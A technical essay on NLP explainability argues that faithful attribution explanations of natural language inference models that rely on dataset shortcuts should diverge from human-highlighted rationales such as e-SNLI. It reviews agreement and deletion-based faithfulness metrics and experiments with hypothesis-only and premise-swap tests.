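# Why faithful explanations of shortcut-reliant models should disagree with human rationales

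## Background: inference datasets, human rationales and two standards for explanations

One common way to explain a text classifier's label is to identify the input words that mattered. Researchers judge such explanations by whether people find them convincing and whether they correctly describe what the model did. One explanation can meet both standards if the model works from the same evidence a person would use. The standards conflict when the model reaches the right label through a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data but that nobody expects to hold once the data change slightly. Natural language inference (NLI) is convenient for studying this conflict because its best-known dataset contains well-documented shortcuts, and an extended version of that dataset records which words people regard as the evidence.

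### One premise, three hypotheses

An NLI example consists of two sentences. A reader takes the first, the premise, as true and decides whether the second, the hypothesis, follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or could go either way (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which holds 570,152 such pairs. They took existing photo captions as premises and paid about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write the hypotheses. Each worker read a caption, without the photo, and wrote one sentence for each label. The instructions demonstrated this on the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

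| Label | What the worker had to write | Example in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A caption that is definitely true of the photo | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | A caption that might be true of the photo | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | A caption that is definitely false of the photo | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

Contradiction in this sense depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Otherwise, two dogs could run through a field while other pets sit on a couch somewhere else, and the sentences would not conflict. Captions make that assumption natural, which is part of why Bowman and colleagues used them. For about a tenth of the pairs, they also asked four more workers to choose a label. At least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of these cases, and the majority choice became the gold label,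 which is used as the correct answer.

### How the label gets into the hypothesis

Workers who have to write three sentences for every caption soon settle on a few tricks to get through the task. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, inferred several of these tricks from word counts. For entailment, workers seem to have generalised, replacing "dog" with "animal", "beach" with "outdoors", and an exact number with "some" or "at least". For neutral sentences, they added a plausible detail that the caption leaves open, such as an adjective ("tall", "sad") or a purpose. For contradiction, they used negation or an activity incompatible with the caption, such as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any caption. "Cat" is also common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

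Annotators use much the same tricks to write hypotheses for different captions, so over thousands of captions a word like "sleeping" appears mostly with one label and predicts that label even without the premise. Gururangan and colleagues use the term "annotation artifacts" for regularities that come from the way people wrote the data and that predict the label without being a reason for it. An artifact that lies entirely in the hypothesis is called a hypothesis-only cue.

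Sentence length is another such cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), whereas 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Workers probably wrote some of the short ones by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words found in their premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. No single cue covers much of the data, though. Even the words that best predict a label are fairly rare, which Gururangan and colleagues take as a sign that workers used many different tricks.

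The instructions may have introduced some of the cues. Their entailment example contains both "animals" and "outdoors" and leaves out the number of dogs, and their neutral example adds a purpose. For SNLI, this is only a plausible reading of the word counts. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence from 14 other benchmarks, most of them for question answering. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions shared one word pattern, and workers repeated it in about 60% of the items they then wrote. A comparison on two of the benchmarks found that the pattern was much rarer when workers wrote items without seeing examples.

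Language models given the same task as SNLI's crowdworkers leave similar patterns in their text. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions, almost unchanged, to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training hypotheses, mostly in those labelled as contradictions. A classifier given only the hypotheses correctly labelled 86 to 96% of the models' pairs, compared with 72% of SNLI's. Boredom and piece rates cannot explain this result for models, so the design of the task looks like a sufficient cause. The labels were also good. On a sample of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's.

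That last result fits a point Gururangan and colleagues stress, that artifacts do not make any particular example wrong. "The pets are sitting on a couch" does contradict the premise about the running dogs. The problem is how words are distributed across the labels. In the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak analysed, 81% of the hypotheses with the word "couch" are contradictions, so a model can get this example right from "couch" alone and give the same label as a model that compared running with sitting. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), MultiNLI was built in much the same way, with premises from nine sources. It also contains artifacts, though weaker ones.

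### What people marked as evidence

A human rationale is the set of words or sentences that a person marked as evidence for a label. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) collected these marks for SNLI in *e-SNLI*. They showed workers the premise, the hypothesis and the gold label and asked why the label holds. Workers highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote an explanation that had to include at least half of the highlighted words.

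The highlighting rules differed by label. Workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise for an entailment pair and at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction pair. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. Camburu and colleagues intended this last rule to emphasize the asymmetry of the neutral relation and to stop workers from mixing up the two sentences. They collected one explanation for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair.

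The workers knew the answer before they marked anything, so a highlight records how a person justifies a label, which may differ from how that person would have found it. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) describes the highlights as a by-product of getting people to write explanations. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of explanation datasets, argues that highlights for neutral pairs do not justify the label at all. In one of its examples, the premise is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis describes a man in white shorts running on the sidewalk. The highlighted words are "man running on the sidewalk", and a reader could not tell from those words alone that the pair is neutral.

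Researchers also disagree about whether e-SNLI highlights are complete. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, class them as more or less complete, and Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, expect the same. Wiegreffe and Marasović object that for neutral and contradiction pairs the guidelines accepted an explanation with a single piece of evidence. The guidelines seem to support their objection. Camburu and colleagues also encouraged workers not to highlight words that the two sentences share, so the lack of a highlight is weak evidence that a word is irrelevant. Carton and colleagues report that people marked close to 40% of the words in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral ones, and the ban on premise words must account for some of that difference.

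### Scores from a model, and two ways to judge them

An attribution method scores each input word by its influence on the model's prediction. For the hypothesis about the pets, a method might give "couch" 0.5, "sitting" 0.3 and the other words scores near zero. Gradient-based methods calculate the scores from how much the output would shift if the input changed very slightly. LIME, another widely used method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simpler model to the results. People usually view the scores as a heat map, with darker shading on higher-scoring words.

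*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Most later work follows these definitions. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a separate program trained on human-written explanations may write a convincing one-sentence justification for each prediction, but nothing in its training ties that sentence to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation perhaps the worst case when the stakes are high, such as when a judge reads one next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

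They therefore argue that a test of faithfulness should not include human judgements of an explanation's quality. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, since anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation. They would also exclude gold labels from the test, because a wrong prediction needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does. Finally, they want faithfulness graded on a scale rather than marked as pass or fail, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail in some cases.

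Faithfulness still needs a test. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a heat-map amounts to a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and that deleting parts of the input can check this claim. If the model relied on the high-scoring words, removing them should change its prediction.

### The measures, with an example

The usual agreement score compares two sets of words. Let E be the words that the explanation marks and H the words that the person marked. Then

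precision = (number of words in both E and H) / (number of words in E)

recall = (number of words in both E and H) / (number of words in H)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0, for no shared words, to 1, for identical sets. Human annotators do not agree perfectly with each other. On the e-SNLI test set, DeYoung and colleagues found a mean F1 of 0.80 between single annotators and the majority of three. This slightly overstates their agreement, because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority.

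For faithfulness DeYoung and colleagues propose two other measures. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives to its predicted label on the full input x, m(x without E) for the probability of that same label after deletion of the marked words, and m(E) for its probability when only the marked words remain. Then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without E)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(E)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the marked words lowered the model's confidence in its prediction, and low sufficiency is good because it means that the marked words alone were enough to maintain that confidence. When an attribution method scores words without selecting a set, DeYoung and colleagues take the highest-scoring ones. They either take as many words as people marked on average in that dataset or, for their main results, take several fixed percentages of the input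 and average the results.

The earlier example of the dogs and the couch, with invented numbers, shows how these scores are calculated. An annotator highlights "running", "field", "sitting" and "couch", and the explanation marks "pets", "sitting" and "couch". Two words are in both sets, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57. The model gives contradiction a probability of 0.95 on the full input, 0.35 without the three marked words and 0.90 on those three words alone. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and both values are good.

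If a second annotator highlights only "running" and "sitting", F1 drops to 0.40, while comprehensiveness and sufficiency stay the same. If we keep the first annotator but switch to a model that still gives contradiction 0.94 after the deletion, comprehensiveness falls to 0.01 and F1 remains 0.57. F1 compares the explanation with a person's highlights, so the model affects it only through the words the explanation marks. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency compare the explanation with the model's behaviour, without using the highlights.

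The direction of the sufficiency scale varies between papers. Carton and colleagues set negative differences to 0 and subtract the result from 1, so higher values are better. The 0.05 above would be 0.95 on their scale.

Deletion tests also have weaknesses. Wiegreffe and Marasović note that if the word "great" occurs twice in a film review and an explanation marks one occurrence, deleting it may change nothing even though the model used it. Some models also predict the same label by default when they receive no text, and for that label an empty explanation scores as perfectly sufficient. Heat-maps rely on a further assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg state but do not endorse, that the parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption fits NLI poorly, since "sitting" contradicts the premise only because the premise contains "running".

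Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also conflict, because a model's prediction may depend on words that are not enough to produce it alone. Carton and colleagues show an e-SNLI pair in which a man sits on a couch in the premise and lies on it in the hypothesis, and the annotator highlighted only the two verbs. Removing the verbs cut the model's probability for its label by 0.999, and keeping only the verbs cut it by 0.998.

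## The argument and its limits

If a model relies on a shortcut, a faithful explanation of its prediction has to mark the shortcut, whatever a person would have highlighted. The effect on agreement scores follows from the definition of F1:

1. The model reaches its label by relying on a set of words, M.
2. A person marked a set of words, H, as the evidence for that label.
3. A faithful explanation marks the words the model relied on, so its set E is M.
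4. Its agreement score is F1 = 2 × |M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|), where M ∩ H is the set of words in both M and H, and the bars count the words in a set. The overlap between M and H therefore fixes the score.
5. An explanation that marks H scores 1. If M and H differ, this explanation is false, and it still scores higher than the true one.

Training determines M and the annotator determines H before anyone runs an attribution method, so improving the method cannot raise the score of a faithful explanation.

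Small departures from the truth can also raise F1. If a developer starts from E = M and drops a word that the model used but the person did not mark, the top of the fraction stays the same and the bottom shrinks, so F1 rises unless it was 0. If the developer instead adds a word that the person marked but the model ignored, the top grows by 2 and the bottom by 1. Since the fraction was below 1, F1 rises in this case too. A developer who keeps whichever version of a method agrees better with people will therefore move E away from M and towards H.

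*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) gives an example from real data. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in a collection of posts from 20 internet newsgroups, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier trained on the collection probably learns to treat the name as a sign of electronics. In a post by someone called Joel Kolstad, one attribution method marked the name as relevant and the human annotator did not, so an agreement score would count the mark as the method's mistake. The example illustrates the argument well, but it is only moderate evidence because Poerner and colleagues infer from the word counts that the classifier uses the name.

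The argument also assumes that M is a set of words, which is not true of every shortcut. A model that guesses "neutral" because the hypothesis is long relies on no particular word, so no set of highlighted words would describe it faithfully.

### Four invented cases

The location of the shortcut determines how far a faithful explanation's score falls. Suppose experimenters add the meaningless token "zq" to every contradiction in the training data, much as researchers have done to test attribution methods, and the model learns to answer "contradiction" whenever the token appears. The premise is "Two dogs run across a field" and the hypothesis is "zq Two dogs are sleeping in a field". A person highlights "run" and "sleeping". The faithful explanation marks "zq" and scores 0, while an explanation that marks the two verbs scores 1, although the model used neither.

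If the model instead relies on "sleeping", one of SNLI's contradiction cues, with the token removed, the faithful explanation marks only "sleeping". Its precision is 1/1 and its recall is 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. The false explanation, which marks both verbs, still scores 1.

The same premise entails the hypothesis "Two dogs are outdoors". The model relies only on the word "outdoors", which tops the list of entailment words that Gururangan and colleagues compiled for SNLI. A person would infer "outdoors" from "field", but which words that person highlights depends partly on how diligent they are. According to *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the e-SNLI instructions encouraged workers to highlight hypothesis words in entailment pairs but did not require it. The faithful explanation therefore gets an F1 of 0.67 if the worker marks both "field" and "outdoors", but 0 if the worker marks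 only "field".

The last pair is neutral, with the premise "A man waits" and the hypothesis "An old man waits". The person highlights "old" because the premise doesn't give the man's age. The model also relies on "old", but because the word is common in neutral hypotheses. M and H are identical, so the faithful explanation scores 1 even though the model never used the premise.

| Pair and cue | H | M | F1 if the explanation marks M | F1 if it marks H |
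|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, planted "zq" | run, sleeping | zq | 0 | 1 |
| Contradiction, "sleeping" | run, sleeping | sleeping | 0.67 | 1 |
| Entailment, "outdoors", both sentences highlighted | field, outdoors | outdoors | 0.67 | 1 |
| Entailment, "outdoors", premise only | field | outdoors | 0 | 1 |
| Neutral, "old" | old | old | 1 | 1 |

The planted token is the only cue here that would look strange in a heat-map. A reader who sees "sleeping" shaded in a contradiction, or "outdoors" in an entailment, will probably find it sensible, and both words do belong to the evidence. The worrying sign is that nothing in the premise is shaded.

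F1 can hide a model's failure to use the premise because it pools the premise and hypothesis. If a person highlights k words and the model relies on only one of them, a faithful explanation scores 2/(1 + k), which is 0.67 for two highlighted words and 0.50 for three. Single annotators of e-SNLI reach only about 0.80, so 0.67 would look respectable. Premise recall, the share of highlighted premise words that the explanation also marks, is more informative. On e-SNLI's entailment and contradiction pairs, where every rationale includes a premise word, a model that uses only the hypothesis will have a premise recall of 0 if its explanations are faithful.

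This check isn't possible for neutral pairs, because the annotators could not highlight the premise, so there are no premise highlights against which to measure recall. The evidence has to come from changing the input. If the premise becomes "An old man waits", the correct label for the same hypothesis is entailment, but a model that relies on "old" will still answer "neutral".

*A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) compares e-SNLI highlights with attention, the weights that a network gives to words as it processes them, but only for entailment and contradiction pairs. This excludes the neutral pairs, on which a model can ignore the premise and still match the human highlights perfectly. It does not address cues like "sleeping" and "outdoors", although the study mentions that SNLI contains such artifacts. The study's stated aim is to measure plausibility,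 for which the highlights are a suitable standard.

### One score for two claims

An agreement score tests two claims together. The first is that the model relies on the evidence people use (M = H), and the second is that the attribution method correctly identifies what the model relied on (E = M). If both are true, the explanation matches the human rationale (E = H) and agreement is perfect. But perfect agreement shows only that the claims are either both true or both false, because an explanation that matches the human rationale is wrong about the model whenever the model relies on something else. When E differs from H, at least one claim is false, but an auditor cannot tell from the score which one.

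| Agreement | Does the model use the human evidence? | Is the explanation faithful? | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | Yes | A sound model, correctly explained |
| High | No | No | A shortcut behind human-looking highlights |
| Low | No | Yes | A shortcut, correctly explained |
| Low | Yes | No | A sound model, badly explained |
| Low | No | No | A shortcut, and an explanation that marks something else |

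Even a "yes" in the second column does not guarantee that the model and the person reason the same way. The model that answers "neutral" because of "old" uses the same word as the person, but for a different reason.

This ambiguity also arises with images. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) considered scoring attribution methods by how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. In one picture of a cabbage butterfly, their method also put weight on the leaf. The leaf may have helped the network recognise the butterfly, in which case this score would penalise a correct attribution. They could think of no empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method.

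*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) traces the same observation through earlier work. A model trained on flawed data learns nonsensical relations, so a truthful explanation of it will look wrong. People cannot tell by looking at the explanation whether the model or the method that produced the explanation is at fault. Even so, of the 312 papers in the review that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020, about one in three supported the method only with examples that looked reasonable.

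Human rationales can also be flawed. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 of their workers' written explanations by hand and found an error rate of 19.55% for entailment pairs, compared with 9.38% for contradiction pairs and 7.26% for neutral pairs. They attribute much of the difference to workers who gave only one of several necessary reasons. Since workers had to build the explanations from the words they highlighted, the highlights for entailment pairs are probably incomplete at a similar rate. Where H is incomplete, a sound model with a faithful explanation can also score low.

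There may also be more than one good explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, argues that no single reference explanation should be the standard for ambiguous or subjective tasks. Comparing a model's explanation with each annotator's separately and keeping the best match would partly address this, but in e-SNLI that is possible only for the validation and test pairs.

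### The objection in the literature

Jacovi and Goldberg reach the same conclusion through their rules against using human judgement or gold labels to test faithfulness. The rule about gold labels applies especially to e-SNLI's rationales, because they justify the correct label. If a model wrongly answers "entailment" for the sleeping dogs, the highlights are evidence for "contradiction", so a faithful explanation of the wrong answer need not match them.

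They also warn against measuring faithfulness by how well people perform a task with the help of explanations, and they support this with an invented system whose heat-maps are unrelated to the model's reasoning. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking heat-maps and distrust the others, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every heat-map misrepresents which words mattered. The example is about user performance, but an agreement score would be misleading in a similar way. People highlight content words far more often than commas, so random content words would sometimes match their highlights, and the system would appear most faithful where the model is correct.

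The remaining rules are that researchers should state which property they are evaluating and should test models advertised as "inherently interpretable" as they would any other model. The first has had some effect, at least on terminology. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, classifies token-level F1 against human rationales as a measure of plausibility.

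*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that agreement scores compare explanations with prior knowledge that is independent of the model, and concludes that the scores provide no useful information about the model's mechanism. This conclusion goes too far. Human rationales are independent of the model, but explanations usually are not, and the two may match because the model uses the same evidence people use.

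*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes as its first "logic trap" the assumption that a neural network makes decisions the way a person does. Deep models often rely on unreasonable correlations even when their answers are correct. In the paper's own experiment, a reading-comprehension model kept most of its answers after the questions were removed. Attribution scores that look absurd may therefore be faithful. The paper concludes that disagreement with human annotations cannot invalidate an attribution score, and that the annotations cannot serve as a quantitative standard. But it concedes that comparisons with people have some value. Many attribution methods, including those based on gradients or on deleting words, don't use human rationales. If such a method picks out the same words that people did, the match most likely comes from the model.

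The concession holds only for methods with no built-in bias toward what people notice. Nauta and colleagues cite a finding from computer vision that some heat-maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the classifier. People readily assume that the outlined object is the reason for the classification. A text method that favoured rare nouns and verbs would similarly gain agreement with human rationales, whatever the model had learned. One safeguard is to run the method on an untrained copy of the model, where any agreement cannot come from learning.

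The other half of Ju and colleagues' conclusion, that disagreement cannot count against an attribution method, also depends on the model. Suppose an auditor believes with probability p that the model uses the human evidence and with probability q that the method is faithful, and treats the two as independent. Leaving aside cases in which two errors happen to cancel out, agreement is low whenever at least one claim is false. After seeing low agreement, the auditor should believe that the method is faithful with probability

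q(1 − p) / (1 − pq)

Suppose the initial confidence in the method is 0.8 (q = 0.8). If the model very probably uses the human evidence (p = 0.9), low agreement with human rationales reduces that confidence to 0.29. If the model probably relies on shortcuts (p = 0.2), confidence falls only to 0.76. Disagreement therefore counts against a method when there are strong independent grounds for thinking the model sound, but there are no such grounds for a model trained on SNLI, which contains well-known cues.

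### Agreement is not accuracy

In *BAGEL*, a benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) reject the term "explanation accuracy" for agreement with human rationales. These networks classify data made up of nodes and links, such as molecules or citation networks, and earlier work on them had used the term for the match between an explanation and a supposed ground truth. Rathee and colleagues object that an explanation can resemble human reasoning without containing the model's. In their view, low agreement may come from the model's use of correlations that humans would not use or from the explanation method, and it is "impossible to disentangle them".

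Their results support the objection. They turned film reviews with human rationales into graphs, trained four kinds of model on them, and measured how well explanations agreed with the rationales and how faithful they were to the models. For one of these models, a graph convolutional network, class activation mapping (CAM) had the highest F1, at 0.61, but was among the least faithful methods by the deletion tests. Its comprehensiveness was 0.01, so removing the parts it marked barely changed the prediction, and its sufficiency was 0.41, so keeping only those parts made the model much less confident. A plain gradient method had a lower F1, at 0.52, but was far more faithful, with a comprehensiveness of 0.39 and a sufficiency of 0.02. Choosing between the two by agreement would therefore have meant choosing the less faithful explanation.

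The comparison is a little rough because Rathee and colleagues calculated F1 from the words with above-average scores and the deletion measures from several fixed percentages of the input. How scores are turned into a set of words matters a good deal. GradCAM, a relative of CAM, had the lowest F1 of all the methods on each of the four models, but the highest agreement on each when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which uses the scores without a cut-off.

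A method that learns from human rationales carries a greater risk than one that happens to resemble them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, discuss systems with two parts: a selector that picks some words from the text and a predictor that chooses the label from those words alone. Researchers have generally counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor sees nothing else. In the paper's invented counterexample, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the viewer was "only disappointed" by its length. The selector has learned to imitate human highlights, but it has also learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews. It chooses "negative" because of "Iran", then gives the predictor "disappointed", a word that people would accept as a reason. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii"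 would change the label, but the explanation doesn't show this.

There are signs that real selectors make part of the decision. For several systems of this kind, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the selected words, not the words themselves. On film reviews, it predicted one system's decisions 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They note that this does not prove that the system's own predictor used the positions. They still consider the pursuit of plausibility an ethical problem, because people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, while a plausible explanation serves to persuade them that it was right.

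### What human rationales can test

Human rationales are still useful despite these objections. If an auditor has good independent evidence that an explanation is faithful, E can stand in for M. The agreement score then measures how far the model relies on the evidence people use, and low agreement is a finding about the model. Rathee and colleagues use rationales in this way. They class faithfulness as a measure of explanation methods and plausibility as a measure of the trained model, used to check whether it is right for the right reasons. For the model that relies on "sleeping", an F1 of 0.67 with a premise recall of 0 would give an auditor the information they need.

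The argument then depends on the independent evidence. One approach is to require mathematical properties of the attribution method, with no reference to people. Sundararajan and colleagues took this approach after giving up on empirical tests. One of their requirements, sensitivity, is that if an input and a neutral baseline differ in a single feature and the model's outputs for the two differ, that feature must receive some credit. Plain gradients fail this requirement. For example, a model with one input and the output f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) outputs 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so the change in x accounts for the whole change in output. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0 and the method gives x no credit.

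Such requirements rule out some bad methods but leave more than one acceptable. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. Both inputs are 0 at the baseline, and the example to be explained has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input and gives all the credit to x₁. Another method averages each input's effect over the orders in which the inputs could change, and splits the credit equally. They call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

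The same difficulty can arise in NLI. A model that properly compares the premise and hypothesis needs evidence from both, somewhat as the smaller-of-two model needs both inputs. One defensible explanation method might still credit only the hypothesis word, while another credits words in both sentences. An explanation that omits the premise word is therefore strong evidence of a shortcut only if other tests support that conclusion.

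Tests that change the input have a similar weakness. Ju and colleagues could make any of three attribution methods score best by changing how such tests modified the words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. "Independently established" can therefore mean only that several tests with different weaknesses support the same conclusion.

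*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces the disagreements to differences over what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine their results. It argues that a concrete setting can narrow the choice of criteria. In NLI, the most important claim is often just that the model used the premise. The most direct comparison keeps the hypothesis fixed and changes the premise so that the correct label changes. This works equally well for neutral pairs, where the highlights don't help.

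## Evidence from removing part of the input: do models use the cues?

The argument so far assumes a model that relies on a shortcut. To find out whether real models do, researchers usually remove part of the input that a person would need and check whether the model still answers correctly. They have used such experiments to support three claims: that the data contain a cue, that a model given only part of the input can use it, and that a model given the whole input does use it. The argument about explanations depends on the third claim, because auditors explain models that see both sentences.

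### Labels from the hypothesis alone

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs, on hypotheses without their premises. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would get 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. MultiNLI's cues, which depend less on photographs than SNLI's "outdoors" and "sleeping", include "some" and "something" for entailment, "because" and "popular" for neutral, and negations such as "never" and "nothing" for contradiction.

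Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test with a neural network on ten datasets and beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The gain was largest on SNLI, at 35 points, and was 21 points on SPR, a dataset generated by a program from annotations about the participants in an event. The network scored 86.6% on SPR, higher than the best published result for a model given both sentences, 80.6%. But success without the premise doesn't always come from an annotation artifact. One SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and judges usually are aware of what they dismiss, so a model may get such pairs right from knowledge of the world. Poliak and colleagues accept that this could count as language understanding, if not quite as inference from a premise.

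### Models that see both sentences

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set into Easy pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly, and Hard pairs, which it had mislabelled. They tested three of the best full-input models of the time on both parts.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, Easy | MultiNLI, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
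| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

(Accuracy in %; the MultiNLI columns are for the test set with the same genres as the training data.)

They concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The drop of 20 points or more fits that conclusion, but the table also shows that the models use the premise. A model that copied fastText's choices would score 100% on the Easy pairs and 0% on the Hard ones. Even BERT, a much stronger language model, gets only about 70 to 72% of SNLI right from hypotheses alone, so DIIN must rely on the premise for a good part of its 86.5%.

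Hard pairs may also be harder for other reasons. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) replaced SNLI premises with generated pictures and asked GPT-4o to label the hypotheses. GPT-4o was considerably less accurate on Hard pairs, and so was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which was trained on NLI and given the original text. Ignatev and colleagues suspect that both models use hypothesis cues. But they did not train GPT-4o on the task, so its lower accuracy could equally mean that Hard pairs are more difficult to judge.

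Deleting part of the input from a model trained on whole inputs tests more directly whether the model uses the cues. Ju and colleagues did this with RACE, a dataset in which a model must choose one of four answers to a question about a document. Their BERT model was 65.7% accurate. When they replaced the questions with empty strings, it kept its answer on 64.0% of items (68.4% of those it had answered correctly and 55.4% of those it had answered wrongly). In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1. The model therefore still answered at least 45% of all items correctly without the question (65.7% × 68.4%), compared with 25% for guessing.

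Ju and colleagues take it as obvious that people would behave differently, but they did not test any people. In their example, the options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent", and a person could guess from these that the question is about someone's attitude. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues also point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) that a model trained on complete inputs has never seen one with a part missing. Its answer may reflect how it reacts to unfamiliar input rather than how it normally works. It might also use the question when there is one and fall back on the options when there isn't. The RACE result therefore shows that the model often doesn't need the question, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model ignores it.

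### Changing the premise

A better test replaces the premise with another real sentence. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 300 SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise by hand so that the hypothesis needed a different label. In one original premise, a little girl walks an ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the edited premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the correct label becomes entailment. One author made the edits, and the other labelled the new pairs without seeing the intended label.

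A RoBERTa model trained on both sentences was 91% accurate on the ordinary test set. It then labeled the edited pairs, 50 for each change of label.

| Original label | New label: entailment | New label: neutral | New label: contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that ignored the premise would have repeated its original answer and scored close to 0. This model averaged 73%, so it uses the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only result is a warning that full-input models might ignore the context, not proof that they do.

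They also describe accuracy on the edited pairs as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% for neutral pairs turned into entailments, the same change as in the invented example of the old man waiting. That result is the clearest sign of a shortcut in the table, although with 50 pairs it is uncertain by about 14 points either way, and some of the edits may have been debatable.

Elazar and colleagues automated the idea. They took pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, replaced the premise with a random one from the same dataset, and counted how often the model's answer changed. An unrelated premise should make almost any hypothesis neutral, and the correct label changed in all 50 swapped MultiNLI pairs they sampled. But DeBERTa-large, which was 91.3% accurate on MultiNLI, changed its answer in only 68.6% of cases, and the rates for the twelve models tested ranged from 46.9%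 to 81.8%. On RTE, an older and smaller NLI dataset, the same kinds of model changed 97 to 100% of their answers.

So a model's reliance on the hypothesis depends on its training data, but a strong partial-input result does not predict that reliance well. On several reading-comprehension datasets, models given only part of the input scored far above the baseline, yet models trained on the whole input changed more than 95% of their answers after a swap. You can't tell how much a model relies on the hypothesis from its accuracy either. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped premises, labelled neutral, to the training data of the model T5-large, the share of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Faithful explanations of the two versions should often differ, even though their accuracy is the same.

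The test leaves out neutral predictions, and Elazar and colleagues could not use it on SNLI because only 70% of a sample of random pairs were neutral. Two random photo captions often both mention "a man", and many such pairs are contradictions because SNLI assumes both captions describe the same scene. A model could also pass the test by relying on word overlap, since a randomly chosen premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

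### Shortcuts that use both sentences

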